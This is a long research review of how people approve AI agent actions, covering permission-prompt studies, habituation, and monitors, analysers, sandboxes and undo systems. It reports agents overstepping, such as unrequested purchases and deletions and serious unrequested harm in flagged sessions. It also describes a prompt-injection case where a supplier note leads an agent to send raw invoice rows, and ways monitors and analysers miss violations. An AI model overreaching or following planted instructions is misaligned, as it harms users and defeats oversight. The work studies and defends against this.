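Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and developed it into ERC-7730. On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation and a group of wallet developers and security firms relaunched it as a shared standard, and the foundation took over the registry. According to Bruikman, the aim is to make clear signing the default on Ethereum.

It isn't the default yet. Sourcify's list of working implementations, from around August 2026, has three wallet makers (Ledger, Trezor and Ambire) and two software libraries that other wallets can use. MetaMask contributed to the project but isn't on the list. The security firm Cyfrin had published a first round of attestations. Sourcify was still asking wallet developers what held them back, and suggested they might not trust the registry yet or might have other priorities. It also said many wallets still didn't even decode the names and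 inputs of the functions being called.

The standard was still a draft in November 2026, and its first version was already obsolete. Only a few months earlier, Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* had described Ledger's tools as built for that version. The registry is on GitHub. Developers have proposed replacing it with a registry on the blockchain, *ERC-8283*, where anyone could add descriptors without permission, but wallets would still have to decide whose attestations to accept.

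Coverage depends largely on developers volunteering to write descriptors, as the research firm Four Pillars points out. Ledger requires descriptors in the part of its wallet where people earn returns on their holdings. According to Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, it won't approve an application there if even one of the application's calls lacks a readable description. Elsewhere, a user with a supported device may still get a request that no one has described and have to decide whether to sign it.

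## Do people notice the extra effects, and does a better display help?

Users of coding agents approve almost every request they see. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in one sample week. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, so people stopped roughly one in 200 of all tool calls. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions began with approval requests switched off.

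An approval rate can't show whether anyone read the prompts. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless and useful, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. To find out how closely people read, researchers have to plant requests that people ought to refuse. It also matters whether the prompt states the danger. Someone who approves `rm -rf /` can see the facts on the screen, but the developer who approved "Publish version 2.4?" had no way to see the email. Most experiments so far have tested dangers that the prompt states.

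### What developers say they check

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% did so often for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for reaching the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). Uploading to a registry and sending a mass email would probably both fall under the last type.

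People who read the agent's code carefully weren't much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But respondents who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new text) were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive data without close review.

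Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who hand over more of their work probably hear about more problems and also have more prompts to get through, which seems a likelier explanation than bad news making people careless.

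These findings are all self-reported, and "close review" probably means different things to different developers. The researchers also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

### Dangerous commands in plain sight

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

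Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that the check would have allowed, so combining the two would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the check alone. The other 110 got past both.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to planted instructions.

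The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic's account doesn't list the commands, so it's hard to judge how obvious the danger was.

Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions on real projects too. Anthropic had a model re-grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where a person approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions also aren't typical.

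### Attention over many prompts

Testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who rushed through 50 prompts were careless from the start, habituation would account for only part of the drop.

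*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows the same people over time, which is a better way to look for habituation. It covers 400 repeat reviewers and 11,429 reviews of pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by agents. As reviewers gained experience with these pull requests, they approved them more often, by 14.5 percentage points, and made 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either.

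The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that much of the agents' code was fine. The figures don't show how many faults the reviewers let through. The figures also come from code review, where a reviewer can spend an hour on one change, whereas people have more reason to hurry when answering permission prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as limited, with every harmless question using up some of it. Turan also had reviewers label 125 agent actions for risk, and they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Many actions, then, have no clearly right label. An experiment like Anthropic's avoids this problem by using clear dangers, which should be the easiest to catch.

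### Seeing overreach and approving it

People might do better if they made their decisions before the prompts started. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

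One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only the requests that a model passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the model's help blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6%. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the group with the model's help was smaller and wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

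The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of it. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, of which participants had approved 133 when prompted.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
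| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Selection explains part of the difference between the columns. People who chose "never" for private information didn't get those prompts, so the people who answered them were the more willing ones. But the 39.6% already counts everything that "never" rules blocked, and it is still the lowest of the three. Yan's data don't show why. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already made the decisions.

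In this study, the prompt stated each action in everyday words, including the price or the recipient, and participants accepted it anyway. That isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may want a lounge pass. Approval of the private messages is harder to explain this way. Before the task, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do things like these. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" and later got a prompt for the matching action, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. All three groups reported feeling in control.

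The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 on average. Including the time spent writing the rules, participants took 129 seconds on decisions rather than 142, a difference small enough to be chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned.

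### Dangers that the prompt leaves out

People can't refuse a side effect they can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. These reports show that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but not how often, because people don't report vague prompts that turn out to be harmless.

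The only large-scale figures comparing partly hidden dangers with obvious ones come from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from the game. Players approved obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, only 11.7% of the time. They approved three commands of the form `npm run analyze`, which start a script with a familiar name, 52.5% of the time. They approved other commands that sent data out or ran foreign code 28.4% of the time.

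The game showed what the scripts contained in a log just above the prompt. For `npm run analyze`, the log showed that the script would send a report to an outside server, and 64.7% of players still approved it. Showing the effect somewhere on the screen was evidently not enough. A developer who had to open the release script to learn about the email would be in a similar position.

This is weak evidence because about a third of the game's commands were threats, players were racing a timer, and many came from a programmers' forum. Three commands are also too few to show that the familiar script name made the difference. Players also made the opposite mistake, and 45% of the time they refused a harmless command that clears old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

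### Four displays of the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of hidden effects so far. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the raw invoice rows, and it then requests approval to send this file to the auditor.

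Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows where the contents came from can tell that the action breaks the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the call and its arguments.

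Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, with 20 assigned to each of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about legitimate ones, for a total of 960. With each display, 80 of the 120 unsafe requests were cumulative violations and 40 were local ones.

The simplest display gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around their combined consequence. Directly above the buttons, it showed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. Each part of the statement linked to the log entries that supported it. Participants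 had to judge for themselves whether sending the attachment would break the instruction.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
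| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 out of 120 with the full log to 29 out of 120 with the combined consequence. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so rearranging the facts may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. Rearranging them did save about five seconds per decision, and the interval for that saving just excludes zero.

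The combined statement also did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the case where it seemed most likely to help. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses such a chain too much, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

People spent twice as long on each decision when they saw the combined consequence instead of the short description, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. They approved seven fewer legitimate requests out of 120, but also 37 fewer unsafe ones.

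That trade looks good because half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would refuse about 19 extra legitimate requests for every extra unsafe one they stopped. But they probably wouldn't behave the same way. Even with the short description, participants approved only 73% of all requests, whereas users of Claude Code and Kiro approve 97%. Participants were much more suspicious than someone who has seen only harmless prompts all week, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain after such a week.

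A statement of the combined consequence would suit the release well. Suppose again that one of the edited files is a scratch note with a database password in it. A prompt that lists "commit 14 files" and "upload the package" includes both actions, but the developer would have to connect them herself. "This will publish a file that contains the database password" would be hard to misread. It would also be harder to produce, because the display in the study described files that the agent had already made, whereas all four effects of the release would come from a script that hasn't run yet.

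### The monitor behind the display

Participants in the study saw correct statements. In a real product, software has to find the consequence first, so Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that would supply it. The monitor records what the agent's tools do, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file z′ using the inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) stands for the sources behind a file z, then

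`L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)`

The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. This rule is conservative, because a file can stay linked to data it doesn't contain. Before an action runs, the monitor compares these sources with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

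The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate cases. It caught 86% of cumulative violations, compared with 95% of local ones.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without human involvement. For one agent, this reduced the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second agent gave similar results. Both agents ran on small open models, much weaker than those people use in late 2026, so the 43.3% is a poor estimate of how often such attacks would succeed against a current agent. The monitor also needed a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, detection of cumulative violations fell to 64%, and because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the share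 of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%.

A missed violation could be worse with this display than with a plain prompt, because the person would see the original instruction, the exact recipient and a neat statement with links to evidence, but not the important fact. Hossain and colleagues call for a further study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries and measures whether they catch the errors.

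### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

An experiment at Microsoft Research gives some reason to worry about this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a new display for checking the work of an agent that searches the web. The display listed each requirement of the task, marked it as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company used this display and an older one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

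Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they spotted an error, they did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

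The study had only twelve participants, so these results are all tentative. The interval for the time saved includes no difference, and the interval for false confidence barely excludes it. Participants were also checking work the agent had already finished, not deciding whether to approve an action.

The extra confidence isn't surprising, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the marks by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent had wrongly concluded that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Some participants reasoned that because the plan made sense, the answer was probably right. Hossain's monitor avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's account, though a gap in the monitor's record could still falsely reassure people.

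People's confidence is a poor guide to how much they notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which are faults that produce no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. The share of defects they found varied widely from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

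This makes it hard to judge displays that researchers have tested mainly by asking for ratings. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 16 people compare an ordinary permission prompt with one whose options limited what a standing grant would cover. Participants rated their understanding of what they were authorising higher with the second prompt. They may well have understood more, but Yan's participants felt in control even while approving purchases nobody had asked for.

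### One prompt or several

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agent users catch more or fewer unwanted effects when they see the same effects in one prompt instead of several. Wang, Li and Tian describe IsolateGPT, a research system that groups related actions into a single decision to reduce the number of prompts while keeping each action visible.

The closest evidence comes from cookie notices. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020) gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added these notices to the pages they visited. One version allowed only one answer for everything. Others added a list of separate purposes, a list of companies, or both, on the same page. The list of purposes reduced the share of people who accepted everything by 8.8 percentage points, the list of companies by 20.0, and both lists together by 11.9.

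In this experiment and a related one with the same people, only 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3%) used the separate choices to select particular purposes or companies. The lists seem to have worked more like a warning, which led some people to refuse everything. Showing the developer four effects with four tick boxes might likewise make her cancel the release, when the point was to let her drop only the email. About 93% of responses were made without going past the first page, so a "details" link under "Publish version 2.4?" would probably go unopened.

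A larger experiment suggests that whether the boxes start out ticked matters more than having boxes at all. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the notice that about 36,000 visitors saw on a German shopping website. Given a simple choice between accepting and declining, more people accepted than declined. When the notice listed categories with empty boxes, 0.2% of those who responded accepted all the categories, compared with 84% when the boxes were already ticked.

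Utz and colleagues think the high acceptance of the simple notice could be evidence that bundling distorts consent. Effort could also explain it, because accepting everything took one click on the simple notice and several on the notice with empty boxes. Neither experiment had a right answer, so lower acceptance of tracking doesn't show that people noticed more. Both experiments also put the separate choices on one screen. Four approval prompts spread over an afternoon's work would give the developer four chances to notice the email, but they would also add to the prompts that wear down her attention.

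## Can software list every effect before the action runs?

An approval prompt can warn the developer about the email only if software has already found that effect. Software can look for effects by reading the code, running a tool in dry-run mode, running the action in an isolated copy, or tracking where data goes. How much each method finds depends on the release script. Suppose the developer's script has four lines. The first uses git to commit every edited file. The second, `npm publish`, uploads the package. The third deploys the site by running a compiled program from the hosting company. The fourth, `python notify.py`, sends a request to an outside mailing service, which emails everyone on its "customers" list.

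### Reading the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. For a shell script, the analyser splits the text into commands, works out which program each name refers to, opens any scripts they call, and looks up what the remaining commands do. The result depends heavily on this lookup. *Caruca* (2025) describes the analyser Shseer, which works through a script's possible effects on files but needs a complete specification of every command it encounters. People can write these specifications by hand, or software such as Caruca can derive them from recorded runs.

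The shell is also a difficult language to analyse. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), the analyser ABash found bugs in real projects but can't guarantee correct or complete results, because so much of a shell script's meaning depends on what happens as it runs. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, give an example that a language model wrote to clean up the folder containing the script:

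`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

The line takes the path the user typed, cuts it at the last slash to get the folder, and deletes the folder's contents. But if the user types `sh delete.sh`, there is no slash to cut at, so the `cd` step fails. The folder name comes out empty, and the command becomes `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the user can delete. To predict this, an analyser would need to know how the user will start the script.

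In the release example, the command `./release.sh` alone shows none of the four effects. An analyser that opened the script would find the commit and the upload, since git and npm are well-known tools. It could report that the third line runs a compiled program, but probably not what the program does. It could also open `notify.py` and find the call to the mailing service. The number of customers isn't in the code, because the service keeps the list.

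### Asking for a dry run

A dry run reports what an action would change without making the change. Terraform sets up cloud servers from a written description. Its `terraform plan` command compares that description with the existing servers and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that online services offer such previews so that people could approve an agent's actions before they take effect.

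A good dry run can be informative because the tool's developers know what it does and can make it query remote services. A dry run of `notify.py` could get the list's length from the mailing service and print "would email 1,200 customers".

Someone has to write the dry run, though, usually as a separate path through the code, so it can stop matching what the command actually does. Lamprou and colleagues compared the built-in dry runs of five commands with isolated runs of the same commands. Four dry runs reported the same effects as the isolated runs, except that one described a file rename differently. The fifth, for the copying tool rsync, left out effects when rsync also had to write a log file.

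If the developer's colleague added the email to the release script but not to its dry run, the dry run would list three effects and look complete. If the script had no dry run at all, `./release.sh --dry-run` might publish version 2.4, because many scripts ignore options they don't recognise.

### Running the action in an isolated copy

Lamprou and colleagues built a tool called try that can preview a command whose authors never wrote a dry run. The user types `try` in front of the command, and the tool does the following:

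1. It creates a private view of the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into a separate folder.
2. It runs the command, and every program the command starts, inside that view. Later steps see the changes from earlier ones, so a script behaves much as it normally would.
3. It lists the files that the command added, changed or deleted, and asks whether to apply the changes. The user can accept them, discard them or choose among them.
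4. If the user accepts, it moves the recorded changes into place without running the command again.

Because try records everything the command starts, it also catches the effects of git hooks like the one in Wang's experiment. Lamprou and colleagues tested try on five projects with risky hooks, including one that tried to copy a system file listing the machine's users into the project's README. An earlier tool from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, worked similarly and also listed the network connections a program had made. *ShellVis* (2026) goes further than try's single summary by showing what each command in a script did.

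The isolation covers files, but by default the command can still use the network. If the developer ran the release under try, the script would upload the package, deploy the site and email 1,200 customers before she could choose whether to keep the changes to her files. She could switch the network off, but then the upload would fail. A script that stops at the first error would never reach the email, so the email wouldn't appear in the preview. Even the commit would be hard to recognise, because git stores commits in files with long coded names.

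Agent systems have adopted the same approach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the person reviews them. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent a summary of the changes so the agent can undo any that look wrong. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them without YoloFS, but with it the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a compiled code checker deleted source files.

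In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for normal behaviour. One deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, and the agent remarked on the deletion but accepted it. The person could still have rejected the change at the final review. However, the experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would have noticed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easier to spot than they would be among hundreds of files.

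### Tracking what data an action carries

Software sometimes detects an effect, such as the upload, but misses what makes it serious, such as a database password in a scratch note inside the package. Data lineage tracking, which the monitor in Hossain's study used on the invoice rows, can link the two. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that software should mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the marks across sessions, and block any call that would send the data somewhere unauthorised.

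These links have to survive rewording. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. If the summary no longer contains the exact key, a filter that searched outgoing messages for it would find nothing, but the link would remain. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also tracks what influenced each argument of a call, because an attacker's comment may lead the agent to choose a particular tool even when the tool's name comes from a trusted list.

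Lineage might be the best way to warn the developer about the password, but it wouldn't detect the upload, so another method has to do that first. It also works less well when one script does everything. If the tracker records only that the script read the whole project and produced a package, it has to treat the package as possibly containing any of the project's files. The developer would then see a password warning at every release, even when the scratch note wasn't in the package.

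The table applies each method to the four lines of her script.

| Method | Commit | Upload | Deployment | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only `./release.sh` as typed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Read the scripts too | Found | Found | Finds only that a compiled program runs | Found, without the number of recipients |
| Dry run | Found if its authors included it | Found if included | Found if included | Found if included, perhaps with the number |
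| Isolated copy, network off | Found, as coded file names | At most a failed connection | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Isolated copy, network on | Found, as coded file names | Happens during the preview | Happens during the preview | Happens during the preview |
| Data lineage | Can add which files hold secrets | Can add that the package may contain the password | Can add what data goes to the site | Can add where the text came from |

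### Why no list can be complete

Combining the methods would help, but it still could not list every effect of every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behavior, such as sending an email, and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behavior.

No procedure can always tell in advance whether a script will send email. A script can run any program that sends no email itself and then email the customers, so it sends the email only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such scripts send email could therefore tell whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general.

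Rice's theorem doesn't rule out analysers that are right about most ordinary scripts, or that return "unknown" when they can't determine the answer. The developer's release would be hard to analyse because it involves a compiled program and two outside services, not because of the theorem. It has only four lines and no complicated logic. An isolated run also avoids the theorem to some extent, because it observes one run instead of predicting all of them, but the program may do something different next time.

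Remote services are a more practical limit, because the harness may detect a request leaving the machine but can't detect what the service does next. Other companies' systems might install version 2.4 automatically within minutes of the upload. Santos-Grueiro points out that even a text field can trigger a bot or another automated process, so his system treats a field as harmless only if there is evidence that nothing acts on it. Qu and colleagues note that defences for general-purpose agents are mostly designed on the assumption that tools do only what their descriptions state.

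A preview can also go out of date. If a colleague adds 300 addresses to the mailing list after the developer sees "1,200 customers", the script will email 1,500. Wallet simulations can go out of date too. For files, software can detect the problem. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) stores a fingerprint of the original file with each proposed change, and if the file no longer matches, it sets the change aside for someone to reconcile. Lamprou and colleagues describe try as replacing the original file with the new version, which could presumably overwrite an edit that someone made during the review. A fingerprint would help with the mailing list only if the service offered a way to check whether the list had changed.

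### Marking what the analyser can't classify

If the list will always have gaps, the prompt needs some way to show them. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, starts from an ideal called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

- Trusted software, not the agent, writes the description from the real action.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data goes or whether the action deletes something for good.
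- The description and the answer travel over a channel the agent can't tamper with.
- The approval works only for the action that the person saw.

No analyser can fully meet the condition that every fact be included, so Weng replaces it with a goal that depends on what the analyser can do. The system must show every relevant fact its analyser can reliably extract, and it must apply an "uninspectable" or "high-risk" label to anything the analyser can't classify. The target is zero silent approval bypasses, Weng's term for cases where a security-relevant action runs after approval and the system has shown neither the fact nor the label.

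This goal is honest, but an analyser could meet it without being useful. If it labelled every command uninspectable, it would never cause a silent bypass, but nobody would learn anything from it. In practice, an analyser's usefulness depends on how often it applies the label.

Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines to measure this. It strips common disguises, such as encoding, from commands and reads any script that a command calls. It clears a script only if everything in it stays within a limited set of operations. It tracks where files came from, so running a file that the agent has just downloaded counts as running code from the internet. By default it flags whatever it can't clear, but commands from a trust list of familiar tools pass without a prompt if it finds nothing wrong.

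Weng took 1,330 dangerous commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, and 28,798 examples of normal commands from tldr-pages, a community guide to everyday commands. Other people compiled both sources, so Weng couldn't have fitted them to the prototype.

| Result | Catalogued misuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt says "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
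| Passes silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the misuses, but it labelled most of those "uninspectable", meaning it could not determine what the command would do. It gave the same label to an even larger share of normal commands. A person who saw the label would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the command was dangerous, and would see it so often that they would probably stop reading it. Part of the difference between the two shares arises because the catalogues cover different tools. The prototype marked 83.4% of normal commands uninspectable only because the tool wasn't on its trust list.

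Of the 133 commands that passed silently (10% of the catalogue), only 21 were real misses, such as using a text editor to start another program. Another 85 wrote to scratch folders, 19 wrote project files that become risky only if a later step uses them, and eight did basic things such as creating a folder. The real misses make up 1.6% of the catalogue, though the catalogue doesn't show how often people or agents misuse each tool.

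Every silent pass involved a tool on the trust list, so shortening the list tends to reduce silent passes but raise the uninspectable share of normal commands. Suppose the list includes a text file viewer that can also start other programs. Opening a log with it needs no prompt, but some misuses also get through. If Weng took the viewer off the list, the prototype would catch those misuses but also interrupt everyone who used it to open a log. With an empty list, silent passes would approach zero and the uninspectable share of normal commands would approach 100%.

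Better analysis can help without changing the list. When Weng added checks for writes to system files, password reads by any tool, and commands nested inside other commands, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng argues that software can't escape the trade-off if it only inspects commands just before they start, and that it would have to observe what programs do while they run.

On a smaller set of 22 deceptive actions, the prototype had no silent passes. Weng warns against relying on this result because Weng wrote both the test and the analyser, and reports that an earlier version also had no silent passes on its own tests but missed common misuses. The prototype also refused actions swapped after approval, but this demonstration used only three cases, too few to measure how reliably it does so. Weng assumed, rather than built, the secure display and the guarantee that every action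 passes through the analyser.

For the developer's release, the prototype would probably report some network connections and mark the deployment program as uninspectable. It doesn't check for emails to customers, so she might see the mailing service's address and have to guess that the release would email them.

### Undoing effects, or holding them back

If software can't predict every effect, it could let the action run and undo whatever the person doesn't want. Patil and colleagues proposed this in 2024, arguing that people often find it easier to check a result than to check code. Their system, GoEX, pairs each action with one that reverses it. Developers can supply the pairs, or a language model can write them. GoEX records whether a reversal worked, so that in principle the model gets each one wrong "at most once", though even one failed reversal could be too many on a live website.

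Later systems made undo part of the agent's plan. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. It also describes STRATUS, which uses a separate agent to undo recorded actions. The paper gives the classical definition from automated planning research, in which an action is reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. By that definition the developer's email is irreversible, because a correction only adds another message to 1,200 inboxes. Patil and colleagues accepted that some effects cannot be undone, and for those they proposed restricting the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

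More recent systems delay effects that they can't reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides effects into three main classes. The system runs reversible effects immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It postpones effects that it can easily buffer, such as local file changes. It holds irreversible effects, such as emails, until the whole task is ready to commit. While an email is held, the system tells the agent that it is queued.

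In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings, which may incur a fee, and discards the email before anyone receives it. In a test with 1,000 messages, Atomix blocked all 500 that shouldn't have gone out and released the 500 that should have. This works only if someone has correctly labelled the email tool as irreversible. If the label is wrong, the system sends the message immediately.

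Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, combines delay with isolation and lineage. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, puts external effects in an outbox, and then checks the task as a whole. The rule for committing a task T is

`commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)`

Cₜ stands for what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the system's policy. Cordon may commit the task only if the task satisfies all three, the external effects E are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse the file writes W and deletions D.

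An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built those workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop other kinds. The prototype also leaves the `.git` folder out of its snapshots to save time. Git records commits there, so Cordon would probably miss the first effect of the developer's release.

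With an outbox, the developer could read the actual email and its recipient list before it went out, instead of relying on a prediction. But an outbox can only hold calls that pass through it, and her script sends the email from inside a shell command, so the message would bypass Atomix's email adapter. Cordon blocks network access from shell commands by default, so the script would probably fail at the upload. The company would have to turn the script's steps into separate tool calls.

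Even then, some steps can't wait for the others. If the website installs the package from the public registry, the agent has to actually upload the package before it can deploy the site. Mohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that when several held effects are released, one may succeed and the next fail, because no software above the separate services can make them all act together.

Neither undo nor an outbox helps once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS handles reads differently from changes. If a command tries to open a file such as a private key, and no rule covers that file, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the person about it. Because YoloFS detects the attempt to open the file, nobody has to predict the read from the command's text. Across 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code's ordinary prompts.

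## When should one approval be split into several?

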